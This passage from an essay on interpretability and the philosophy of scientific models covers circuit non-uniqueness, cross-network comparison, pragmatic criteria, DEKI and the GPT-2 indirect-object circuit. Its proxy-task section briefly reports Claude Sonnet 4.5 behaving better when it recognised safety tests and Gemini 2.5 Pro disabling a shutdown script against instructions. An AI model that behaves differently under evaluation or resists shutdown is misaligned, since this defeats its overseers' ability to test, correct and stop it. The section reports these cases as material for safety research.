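In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept the discovery method fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". They sorted words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a control set that sampled words according to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits from these five kinds of prompt across five Pythia models.

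The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between prompts with rare and common words made no reliable difference. The method could detect separate mechanisms, since it did so in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules.

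Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery program picks one circuit from a large set of equivalent ones. The two studies are compatible if varying the prompts mainly changes the dispensable connections, while changing the scoring formula or the replacement values changes what the program searches for. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore can't tell from their diagrams whether they are competing explanations. To find out, the researcher has to run each circuit on the inputs that produced the other, with only its own connections intact. Many earlier evaluations also kept every other connection leaving the circuit's components, which can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

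### Whether two networks share an interpretation

Different networks can also perform the same task with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that track, without error, whether a sequence of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far. A group of hidden units counts as carrying the answer if swaps succeed more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may still follow the same algorithm, since one network can use three units to do what another does with two.

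Comparing two networks' algorithms directly normally requires interpreting both networks first, and each might have several interpretations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva try to avoid this by asking whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

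By this principle, two models are notational variants if exactly the same networks fit both. Replacing OR with its negation, and adjusting the next step to match, doesn't change which networks fit the model, so the two versions are equivalent. The count s and the pair of gates are slightly different models, because a larger network could hold the count in one unit and have no separate parts for OR and AND. Two interpretations that fit the same network aren't necessarily equivalent, since some other network may fit only one of them.

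Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample of them. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Make two variants of the first network by changing or removing components that don't affect the behaviour. The variants should still have the original's interpretation.
2. Do the same for the second network.
3. Take a variant of the first network and check whether its activations are closer to those of its sibling than to those of a variant of the second network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
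4. Make the same comparison starting from the second network.
5. Repeat everything n times and let s be the number of times the sibling was closer, with ties counted in its favour.

```
congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|
```

There are 2n comparisons. If the networks share an interpretation, a sibling should be no closer than a variant of the other network and will win about half the comparisons, so s is about n and congruity is close to 1. If the sibling always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

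Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four programs that sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two that use counting to detect duplicates. They then translated each program into a transformer and produced 100 versions of it with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between models of the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

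They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. If this result is reliable, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion.

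The toy task is the stronger evidence, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and architecture, and either could make activations more similar within a family than between families, whatever algorithm the models use. Two of the Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, for reasons that remain unclear. The result also depends on which components the researcher treats as unimportant, because that choice determines how detailed the shared interpretation has to be. A high score doesn't show what the interpretation is, so researchers still need to explain at least one of the networks.

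### What to do about rivals

One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian version. The two versions postulate different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. This precedent applies only to explanations that agree on every prediction. Someone who accepts {A} as the explanation of the two-pathway network will wrongly expect the output to stay at 0 after an engineer disables A. So we can accept several explanations only if they agree on the questions we intend to ask.

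Another response is to tighten the criteria. Anyone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm, and wants to find it, needs criteria that can single it out. Simplicity is unlikely to be enough. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In the two-pathway network, the preference for small circuits also excludes the best candidate.

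Further interventions are more promising, because they test claims on which the rival explanations differ. But the algorithms that fitted the Boolean networks had all passed the usual swaps with perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally any component it leaves out. This would address the missing pathway, although a strict enough standard may rule out every explanation that a person can read. More than one explanation could still meet the standard, since nobody has shown that any practical set of criteria guarantees uniqueness for a large network.

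The remaining option is to claim only what all the rival explanations share. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, not just the one the method happened to return. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Of the three responses, this is the easiest to carry out with current methods, because nobody has to decide which explanation is right.

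Models that fit equally well sometimes have something informative in common. All 24 readings of the small XOR circuit are consistent with each first-layer unit responding to the number of inputs that are 1, even though they disagree about which unit computes "neither". There is less agreement in Mahale's study, where even statements about early and late layers conflict.

A list of shared components can also be too narrow a summary. The circuits {A} and {B} have no unit in common, so their list would be empty, but both contain a unit that copies X and passes it to the output. A researcher can report this shared function before intervening and discovering that there are two such units.

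## What the user wants to find out: pragmatic criteria

When several explanations fit a network equally well, a researcher can often choose between them by asking what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the output of the two-pathway network can use {A}, but an engineer who plans to disable A cannot. The user's questions play a larger role in some accounts, on which nothing is a model of a network, or of anything else, unless someone can use it to find something out.

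### A relation with three places

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave an early definition of this kind in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). In his definition, an object A* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. He called the relation "inherently ternary" because it involves A*, A and B. He thought definitions that leave out B end up circular or depend on vague talk of "essential features".

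By this definition, the rule "check whether x1 and x2 differ" is an excellent model of the XOR network for a user who asks only about its outputs, and a poor one for a user who asks about its hidden units.

Minsky added that B needs a way to encode questions and decode answers for both A and A*. He didn't expect a clear boundary between coding and knowledge in an intelligent machine, because some of the knowledge is likely to be in the coding. In the contrived map for the XOR network, all the knowledge was in the coding, so the model added nothing.

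Minsky added that A* is a good model, in B's view, if its answers mostly agree with A's on the questions important to B. A model can therefore be bad, as long as "answer" in the first definition means giving an answer, right or wrong. The mistaken rule "1 when at least one input is 1" is then still a model of the XOR network.

### Use, inference and stipulation

Philosophers of science later developed similar views, which differ in how much they require of the user. Van Fraassen requires that someone use the model to represent its target. On his view, a drawing of 26 connected boxes represents GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues used it that way, and another team could use the same drawing to represent a different network.

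In 2004, Suárez proposed an inferential conception of representation with two necessary conditions for A to represent B. People's use of A must direct a competent user's attention to B, and A must allow competent and informed users to draw specific conclusions about B. These conclusions may be false, so an inaccurate model can still represent its target. The name "GPT-2 small" meets the first condition but not the second. Suárez did not offer the conditions as a full definition, because he doubts that there is a deeper relation for philosophers to discover.

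Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen required even less in 2006. In their view, thoughts represent things in some basic way, and everything else represents because people decide that it does. A salt shaker can represent Madagascar if the people at the table agree that it does. Callender and Cohen note that an upturned right hand makes a useful map of Michigan because it has roughly the right shape. A left hand would be less convenient, but it could represent Michigan just as well.

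One objection is that anything can then represent anything. We could stipulate that a coin represents the XOR network, toss it once for each input, and read heads as 1. The tosses would give us an answer to every question about the network's outputs, and on average half of the answers would be right. On a lenient reading, the coin even meets Suárez's second condition.

Callender and Cohen accept this consequence. They reply that stipulation is enough to make one thing represent another, and that the user's purposes determine which representation is better. The coin is therefore a model of the network, but a useless one. However, this reply makes it uninformative to call something a model of the network, and it doesn't explain how anyone learns from a model. We learn nothing about Madagascar by agreeing that the salt shaker represents it. An account of how models inform us therefore has to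 rely mainly on the second of Suárez's conditions, and the difficulty is how strictly to read it.

### When the model does all the reasoning

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, addresses this difficulty for networks that scientists use as models of the world. He contrasts substantive accounts, which explain successful inferences by a relation such as similarity or shared structure, with deflationary accounts such as Suárez's, which refer only to the practices people use to justify those inferences.

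Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord have a more demanding deflationary account. They hold that a model represents its target only if scientists have secured five things:

1. a derivation of the conclusion from the model;
2. a characterisation, which gives the model's elements a meaning in terms of the target;
3. reasons to think that the model, so understood, is relevant to the question;
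4. justified measurements for the model's variables and parameters;
5. the absence of known facts that would defeat the conclusion.

Kieval argues that the usual practice with neural networks lacks the second. Scientists who apply a standard network to weather data don't say which feature of the weather each weight stands for. They are left with what he calls the bare form of surrogative inference, in which they conclude C about the world from the model's output P.

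This leaves deflationists with two options, and Kieval finds neither satisfying. If they insist on characterisation, many successful scientific tools don't represent anything. If they instead count any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another as surrogative reasoning, the notion risks becoming trivial. He thinks Suárez could take the second option, but that it would change what philosophers have meant by "surrogative reasoning".

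The same choice arises for models of networks. With an exact copy of GPT-2 small, a user can correctly answer every question about the original's outputs, including questions about interventions. By Minsky's definition, the copy would be a perfect model for any observer who asks only such questions. But someone who runs the copy is using the bare form of inference, and still can't say why the network gives that output. A user of the two-gate model of the XOR network knows that OR means "at least one input is 1" and can reason from there. Insisting on characterisation makes sense for interpretability, though it is awkward for weather forecasting, because an interpretable model is meant to be more readable than the network.

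A pragmatic criterion therefore has to cover what users can do as well as what they ask. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, defines understanding a machine-learning system in terms of a person's success in using it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts.

Kieval suggests that scientists can justify the inferences by building their knowledge of the target into a network's architecture, without characterising every part. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to push its estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together). Kieval calls this indirect characterisation and thinks it gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect the network to learn real structure.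 Anthropic's researchers similarly gave the features of their replacement model the same layers and residual stream as the target network. But the cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table also had such a design, so the design alone is weak evidence.

### Writing the questions down

None of these accounts says how to compare two models when each answers some questions better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which scores explanations by their expected error on a chosen set of questions, writes the choices involved as a triple (μ, E, D), called an interpretability task. Here μ is a probability distribution over questions about the network, E is the set of permitted explanations, and D measures the error of an answer. (D is no longer the distribution over inputs, as it was for fidelity.) The error of an explanation e is

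```
L(e) = average of D(network's true answer to q, answer from e to q),
       for questions q drawn from μ
```

If even the smallest L is large, E contains no good explanation, as when it contains only linear formulas for the XOR network.

Familiar methods differ in how they fill in the triple:

| Method | Typical question in μ | Permitted explanations E | Error D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear maps from activations to labels | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |
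| Circuit | What is the output on this input? | Parts of the network, run with the rest switched off | Distance between the two sets of output probabilities |
| Interchange interventions | What is the output after this swap? | Ways to match an algorithm's variables to parts of the network | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |

In the last row, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals 1 − L if every swap is equally likely. An IIA of 94% then means an L of 0.06.

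The triple also helps detect claims that go beyond the questions. The probe on the idle unit h3 has an L of 0 for questions about what the activations contain, but not for questions about what the network uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a realistic example in which a linear function predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m. This is limited evidence that the network computes a map of the world, because much of the accuracy is possible without the trained layers. A linear function already explains about 45% of the variance (an R² of 0.45) from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode the words before the first layer. After the embeddings have passed through layers with random weights, R² is still about 0.38. The trained layers do somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference is statistically clear by the end of the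 network. The result is therefore impressive if the user wants to know whether location can be read from the activations, but modest if the user wants to know how much the trained layers added.

Changing μ can also change which explanation is best. Suppose that a user of the two-pathway network will accept only a circuit with a single unit, and wants to know what happens when an engineer disables unit A or unit B. A fraction w of the questions are about A, and the rest are about B. The input is 1 with probability p.

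```
L({A}) = w·p
L({B}) = (1 − w)·p
```

For the same network, {B} is the better explanation if A is more likely to fail (w > 1/2), and {A} is better if B is more likely to fail. If the user also permits {A, B}, that is the best explanation for every w strictly between 0 and 1, so the choice of E matters as well.

Similarly, among the surrogates for XOR, the formula (x1 − x2)² has higher fidelity on the four original inputs, while LIME's first formula has higher fidelity on the whole square. If E contains only these two formulas, LIME's is better when more than about 45% of the questions concern the whole square.

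According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whether a triple is correct depends on the user's purpose, but finding the best explanation is an objective problem once the triple is fixed. This is a reasonable compromise between leaving the choice of explanation to the user and treating it as determined by the network. Its weakness is that a researcher can choose the triple after seeing which one favours a preferred explanation. The framework only requires researchers to report their choice, so that readers can see, for example, that E was a short list of candidates. The paper also leaves studies of what people understand outside its scope. The framework therefore accounts for the questions Minsky's observer asks, but it accounts for the observer's abilities only if the researcher excludes unreadable explanations from E.

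### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Researchers usually test explanations by intervening on a network, but many users care more about what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to find out whether they could predict this from a network's internals.

Each network had to label strings of brackets as true or false. Half the training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were correctly nested, and the other half met neither condition. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking how they nest. The 1,000 test strings had equal numbers but wrong nesting, as in "())(", so the counting rule labels all of them true and the nesting rule labels all of them false. The networks had one to three layers and differed in the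 number of attention heads, the random seed, and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. All of them were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they followed different rules on the test strings.

Li and colleagues then used only familiar strings to look for signs of the nesting rule. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation, because by then there are more closing brackets than opening ones. In some networks, the amount of attention a head gave to each position reliably separated violations from other positions. Li and colleagues predicted that networks with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the test strings.

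Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the networks that rejected most of the strings, 68% had such a head. To test the method on new networks, Li and colleagues measured how often it ranked a network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5.

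| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how similar networks turned out can therefore predict the rule better from the training settings than by looking inside the network. The heads are useful when the combination of depth and weight decay is new.

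Li and colleagues next made every head pay equal attention to all earlier positions. Some heads had always attended more to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often on the test strings after the change, as expected. Other heads had attended to violations only when the string ended on one. Networks with these heads followed the rule more often after the change, so the heads had been interfering with rule-following. Finding such a head was a good basis for predicting that the network checked nesting, but it was wrong to conclude that the head was how the network did so.

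A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model could move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't") or the main one ("Does"). In 59 of the models, Li and colleagues found a head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and 76% of those 59 followed the second rule. They report that the head identified 85% of the models that followed this rule, which implies that about two-thirds of all 79 did. Always predicting the second rule would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 76% using the head. Removing the heads' attention patterns had almost no effect.

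Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that a scientific theory's job is to predict what we observe, whereas realists hold that a good theory describes things that exist, such as electrons. Li and colleagues treat nesting as part of a scientific model of the networks' behaviour, which is good enough if its traces let them predict that behaviour. They don't insist that the networks contain a nesting mechanism. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers link red hair to painkiller tolerance across a population without editing anyone's genes. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their method also needs a population. They learned what the heads signal from hundreds of networks with known behaviour, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model.

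### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more broadly for judging interpretability by its uses. The company's interpretability team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and then a measurable task on today's models, called a proxy task, where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal.

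Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. One labelled direction is a very incomplete model of Claude, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

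The team had less success with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations using only a few active features. It made progress on this measure, but didn't know how small the error had to be or what a smaller error was good for. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few readable features would cope better with new kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false. Autoencoders were still good at revealing unexpected things, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team kept using them for that purpose but gave research on them a lower priority.

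A proxy task can also test understanding itself. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. More generally, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts any test of a non-trivial prediction from a hypothesis, as long as the hypothesis matters for the larger goal.

The method need not involve looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished some maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers read Gemini's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. In Minsky's terms, "it is confused about priorities" was a good model for an observer who wanted to know whether the behaviour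 had a harmless explanation.

### Can success on known questions justify trust on new ones?

Realists object that proxy tasks cover only the questions someone thought to ask. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, concedes that quick feedback is appealing but criticises judging interpretability by a chosen downstream measure. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The most valuable questions may be missing from μ because nobody can formulate them yet.

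The objection's logical point is sound. A good record on questions drawn from μ is evidence about further questions drawn from μ, but it is little evidence about questions of a different kind, because explanations that agree on every known question can disagree without limit on the rest. For example, eighteen of the one-layer bracket networks followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule on the test strings, and instead labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. They did not do this on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. A user who had considered only counting and nesting would have been wrong about these networks whichever rule they chose. Li and colleagues suspect that the behaviour comes from a circuit that the networks formed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings.

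A realist would remedy this by finding the mechanism, since the mechanism will produce the network's answers to new questions as well as old ones. Some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues report that in work by Huang and colleagues, features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one.

But a mechanism identified on familiar inputs may work differently on new ones. A quarter of the bracket heads whose attention depended on the end of the string switched to favouring violations on the test strings. Removing all attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Intervening on familiar inputs would therefore have poorly predicted what the heads did on new ones.

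So the realist is right that past success is not enough, but a mechanistic explanation also has to be tested on new inputs before it is trusted. Google DeepMind similarly recommends asking how a model could do well on one of its proxy tasks but fail at the real goal, and testing on different data. For example, a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. A hypothesis about the mechanism can help researchers choose the new data. If they suspect that the detector relies on admissions, the next test should contain lies without any.

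## Representing a network as something

The statement "X is a model of Y" relates two things, or three if we count the user. But an interpretable model usually presents the network as something, such as a pair of logic gates or a procedure for sorting names. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin studied this kind of representation and took many of their examples from art. A cartoon of a politician as a bulldog involves the drawing, the politician and the idea of a bulldog, so the relation has the form "X represents Y as Z".

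Caldarola and Plebani's *Caricatures and Prop Oriented Make-Believe* gives the example of a drawing that depicts a slow and clumsy person as a monkey. Almost every detail is false, but the drawing can bring out the clumsiness better than an accurate portrait would.

### "Picture of" has two meanings

Goodman thought the phrase "picture of" was ambiguous, because it can describe what a picture refers to or what kind of picture it is. A unicorn picture is a kind of picture, but it refers to nothing, since there are no unicorns. The word "Europe" refers to Europe without depicting it. A representation can also depict one thing and refer to another. For example, Nguyen and Frigg report that the Chicago police use epidemic models to represent crime.

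In Nguyen and Frigg's account, an object shows a subject Z when someone interprets it in terms of Z. For example, the economists Phillips and Newlyn built a machine out of pipes, tanks and pumps. It represents an economy because its users read the flow of water as the flow of money and the setting of a valve as the tax rate. An interpretation is a one-to-one list of such pairings, and a model is an object together with an interpretation. Most scientific models therefore differ from pictures, which may show a horse because viewers see a horse in them.

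### Four conditions

Nguyen and Frigg call their account DEKI, after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. The towing-tank model of the SS Monterey meets all four.

Denotation is the relation between a name and its bearer. The model denotes the liner because the shipbuilder uses it to stand for the liner, and the tip of the model denotes the bow.

An object exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and also refers to it. In a paint shop, a swatch of royal blue exemplifies its colour. The swatch is also rectangular, but nobody in the shop uses it to show that. In the towing tank, the model ship exemplifies its resistance to the water and not its colour. In a travel agent's window it would not exemplify resistance, because nobody could measure it there. (The hydraulic machine has no tax rate, so it exemplifies one only under its interpretation.)

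The key is a rule that converts the exemplified features into features of the target. The key to the London Underground map pairs light blue with the Victoria line. The shipbuilder's key is more complicated because friction and wave-making resistance scale differently. For a model at 1:100 that moves at a tenth of the liner's speed, it is

```
liner's resistance = liner's friction
                     + 1,000,000 × (model's resistance − model's friction)
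```

The shipbuilder measures the model's total resistance and calculates both friction terms from a formula based on experiments with planks.

Finally, the shipbuilder imputes the result to the liner by claiming that it will meet this much resistance. The claim may be false. Nguyen and Frigg call a model accurate to the extent that the target has the features users impute to it.

A key can also weaken a claim. In *Smugglers of reference*, Sartori discusses a well-known mathematical model of predators and prey in which anything that kills both species always raises the share of prey. Real fish populations are less orderly, so the key turns this into the claim that fishing makes the share of prey more susceptible to rising.

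### The circuit for indirect object identification

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published what was, as far as they knew, the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. They drew the resulting circuit as boxes of attention heads connected by arrows.

The drawing denotes GPT-2 small, and the label 9.9 denotes head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Under its interpretation, the drawing exemplifies a division of labour, not its colours or layout. Some heads find the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others move the remaining name to the output. The drawing therefore represents GPT-2 small as a three-stage procedure for handling names.

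The heads compute only with lists of numbers, so a reader needs a key to turn "this head moves names" into a claim about activations. The table gives the key for the three main groups of heads, using the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

| Label | Claim about the activations | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token head | At the second "John", the head attends to the first one and writes down its position | On random text, the heads attend strongly to earlier copies of a word |
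| S-inhibition head (S for "subject") | At the last word, the head attends to the second "John" and makes the name movers attend less to "John" | Replacing these heads' signals makes the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
| Name mover head | At the last word, the head attends to "Mary" and raises the score of "Mary" | Average attention to the right name is 0.59 |

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it makes on a prompt with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the margin, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because replacing their contributions greatly lowered the margin.

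This shows that the three heads matter, but not that they move names. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues took the network's internal state at a name and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The key also corrects some natural misreadings. The algorithm's second step is to remove any name that occurs twice, but the network only shifts attention. The duplicate token heads mainly pass on where the repeated name was, rather than which name it was. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads, and of a related group, with output from prompts in which the position information was different, the margin fell almost as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Output from prompts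 with a different name in the same position made hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that, on prompts from their 15 templates, GPT-2 small prefers the right name largely because these heads interact in this way. Run on its own, the circuit keeps 87% of the network's average margin of 3.56. They could not claim to have found every head that matters. When they removed all three name movers from the network, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a computer search still found groups of heads whose removal left the circuit's margin and the network's up to 3.09 apart.

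How well the circuit predicts new behaviour depends on the key. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts with an extra sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. Taken literally, the algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output. Under a weaker key, repetition only reduces attention to a name, so the network should make more mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. The weaker key predicted the results better, though Wang and colleagues note that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

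### What later work changed

The circuit is now a standard test case, and researchers have more reason to doubt that it is the only good description of how GPT-2 small does the task. Mahale's study showed how much a circuit for this task depends on the method used to find it. Descriptions can also use different parts, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which studies the network's successes and failures on the same task through sparse features instead of attention heads.

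Wang and colleagues' first look at GPT-2 medium suggested more complex behaviour, since some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names. But later studies that Sun and Toneva cite found the same circuit in both networks.

The circuit's fame has made it less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent whose answer matches the published circuit may have remembered it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

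### What the third place adds

DEKI explains how a diagram can be wrong about a network and still be about it. Head 10.7 lowers the score of the name it attends to, and Wang and colleagues call it a negative name mover. If someone drew it as an ordinary name mover, the label 10.7 would still denote that head, so the diagram would be wrong about head 10.7. A relation that consists only of matching cannot explain this, but other accounts that let the user choose the target can.

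Two correct diagrams can also represent the same network as different things. One diagram represents the XOR network as a pair of logic gates, and another represents it as a device that counts its active inputs. Defenders of structural accounts can describe this case too, by saying that there are two state maps.

Labels are harder for them to explain. Suppose we replace "name mover" with "group C" throughout the circuit diagram. The arrows and the result of every intervention stay the same, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) cannot distinguish the two versions. But only the original label leads us to expect that these heads would copy names in other sentences, and the test of what the heads write is evidence that they would. The "as" in "represents as" covers this extra content.

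The extra content can mislead. The induction heads in the circuit are named after heads in earlier work that continue a repeated sequence by predicting the word that followed last time. In this circuit, their output mainly indicates the position of the repeated name, so someone who relied on the label would misunderstand what they do.

Exemplification also explains how a diagram can leave things out without being false. Elgin (2010) argues in *Telling Instances* that a model can differ from its target in any respect that it does not exemplify, so a strictly false idealisation can still give insight. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes no MLPs. GPT-2 small can still do the task if any one MLP after the first is removed, but not if all the later MLPs are removed together. This omission makes the diagram wrong only if readers take it as a claim that MLPs are unimportant.

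This defence could excuse almost any error, since someone could claim after the fact that any false part of a diagram was not exemplified. Researchers can prevent this by stating in advance which features they intend to impute to the network.

### Does the key do all the work?

Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI cannot distinguish justified conclusions about a target from unjustified ones, and that an account of representation should. Frigg and Nguyen (2022) defend the account in *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*. Their defence, as Sartori explains it, depends on separating two kinds of correctness. A conclusion is derivationally correct if the user has read the model and its key properly, and factually correct if the target has the feature the conclusion attributes to it. The model cannot guarantee factual correctness, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere,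 such as a direct check of the target.

A user can read a model correctly and still reach a false conclusion, or misread it and reach a true one. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that leaves out the backup and negative heads. A user could read the smaller circuit correctly and conclude that GPT-2 small would fail without its name movers, which is false. Another user might misread the length of an arrow as the strength of an effect and be right by luck.

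Millson and Risjord argue that the distinction doesn't solve the problem. In the account they developed with Khalifa, justification is part of what makes a model represent its target. By that standard, a diagram drawn without evidence would not represent GPT-2 small. It seems better to say that the diagram represents the network but that nobody should believe it yet. Sartori also argues that their account still depends on denotation, because a conclusion has to be about some target before anyone can justify it.

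Frigg and Nguyen's reply is reasonable as a defence of an account of representation, but it leaves interpretability researchers to decide which keys to accept. Nguyen and Frigg describe the key as a blank for users to fill in, and allow any operation that converts features into other features. The contrived table under which the XOR network "compares" its inputs would therefore qualify. Researchers who want to exclude such keys have to add limits on the map or tests on new inputs, since DEKI provides neither.

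A related objection concerns inductive reasoning, in which conclusions go beyond the evidence. The philosopher John Norton holds that facts about the particular subject, not general rules, make an inductive inference good. For example, we can infer the melting point of a pure metal from one sample because samples of an element are alike, but we can infer less about other waxes from one piece of wax. Critics argue that DEKI cannot accommodate this view, because derivational correctness assumes that a user can follow the model's rules properly before considering the facts about the target. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's account seems to fit Norton's view better, but this means it is no longer neutral between theories of induction.

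Reading a diagram properly and having evidence for it are harder to separate for neural networks than for model ships. Naval engineers knew how to convert resistances before anyone built this model ship. But Wang and colleagues had to discover what "name mover" meant for activations through experiments on GPT-2 small, and the same experiments supported their claims about the network.

### Models as tools

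Artefactualists reject a more basic assumption, that models give knowledge because they represent their targets more or less accurately. They regard models as artefacts, or tools, that people learn from by building and manipulating them. One of them, Tarja Knuuttila, calls the assumption the "representational bind" and wants to loosen it.

Work on sparse networks offers some support for this view. By studying a sparse network's bracket-counting circuit, Gao and colleagues found an error that dense networks also make. They learned this about the dense networks without using a state map to connect the circuit to them. But once they used the sparse network's weakness to predict a weakness in the dense ones, they were treating the sparse network as a stand-in, and their prediction about the dense networks could be true or false. DEKI describes that step well. It explains less about how they noticed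 the weakness, which depended on having a circuit small enough to work through.

In *Representation and Artefactualism*, Sartori (2026) tries to combine the two views. He thinks that some of the artefactualists' criticisms apply only to cruder notions of representation, such as similarity, but that others require changes to DEKI. He does not claim that every successful use of a model involves representing a target. On this view, interpretability researchers can learn from a toy network that stands for no particular system, but an explanation of GPT-2 small still has to be about GPT-2 small.

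### Must an explanation show a mechanism?

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether an explanation has to present its target as a mechanism, meaning organised parts whose activities produce the behaviour. On the representation-as account, a model gives a mechanistic explanation only if it presents its target this way. The representation-of account requires only that the model represent something that is in fact a mechanism, even if the model describes it in other terms, such as an equation.

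The choice affects what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues' circuit diagram has parts and connections, so it could qualify under either account. Their three-step algorithm has steps but no parts, and the same steps could run on different hardware, so by itself it would qualify only under the representation-of account. But that account may be too broad, since even a linear surrogate of GPT-2 small represents something that is a mechanism. Defenders of the account need to require that the model also give some information about how the mechanism works.

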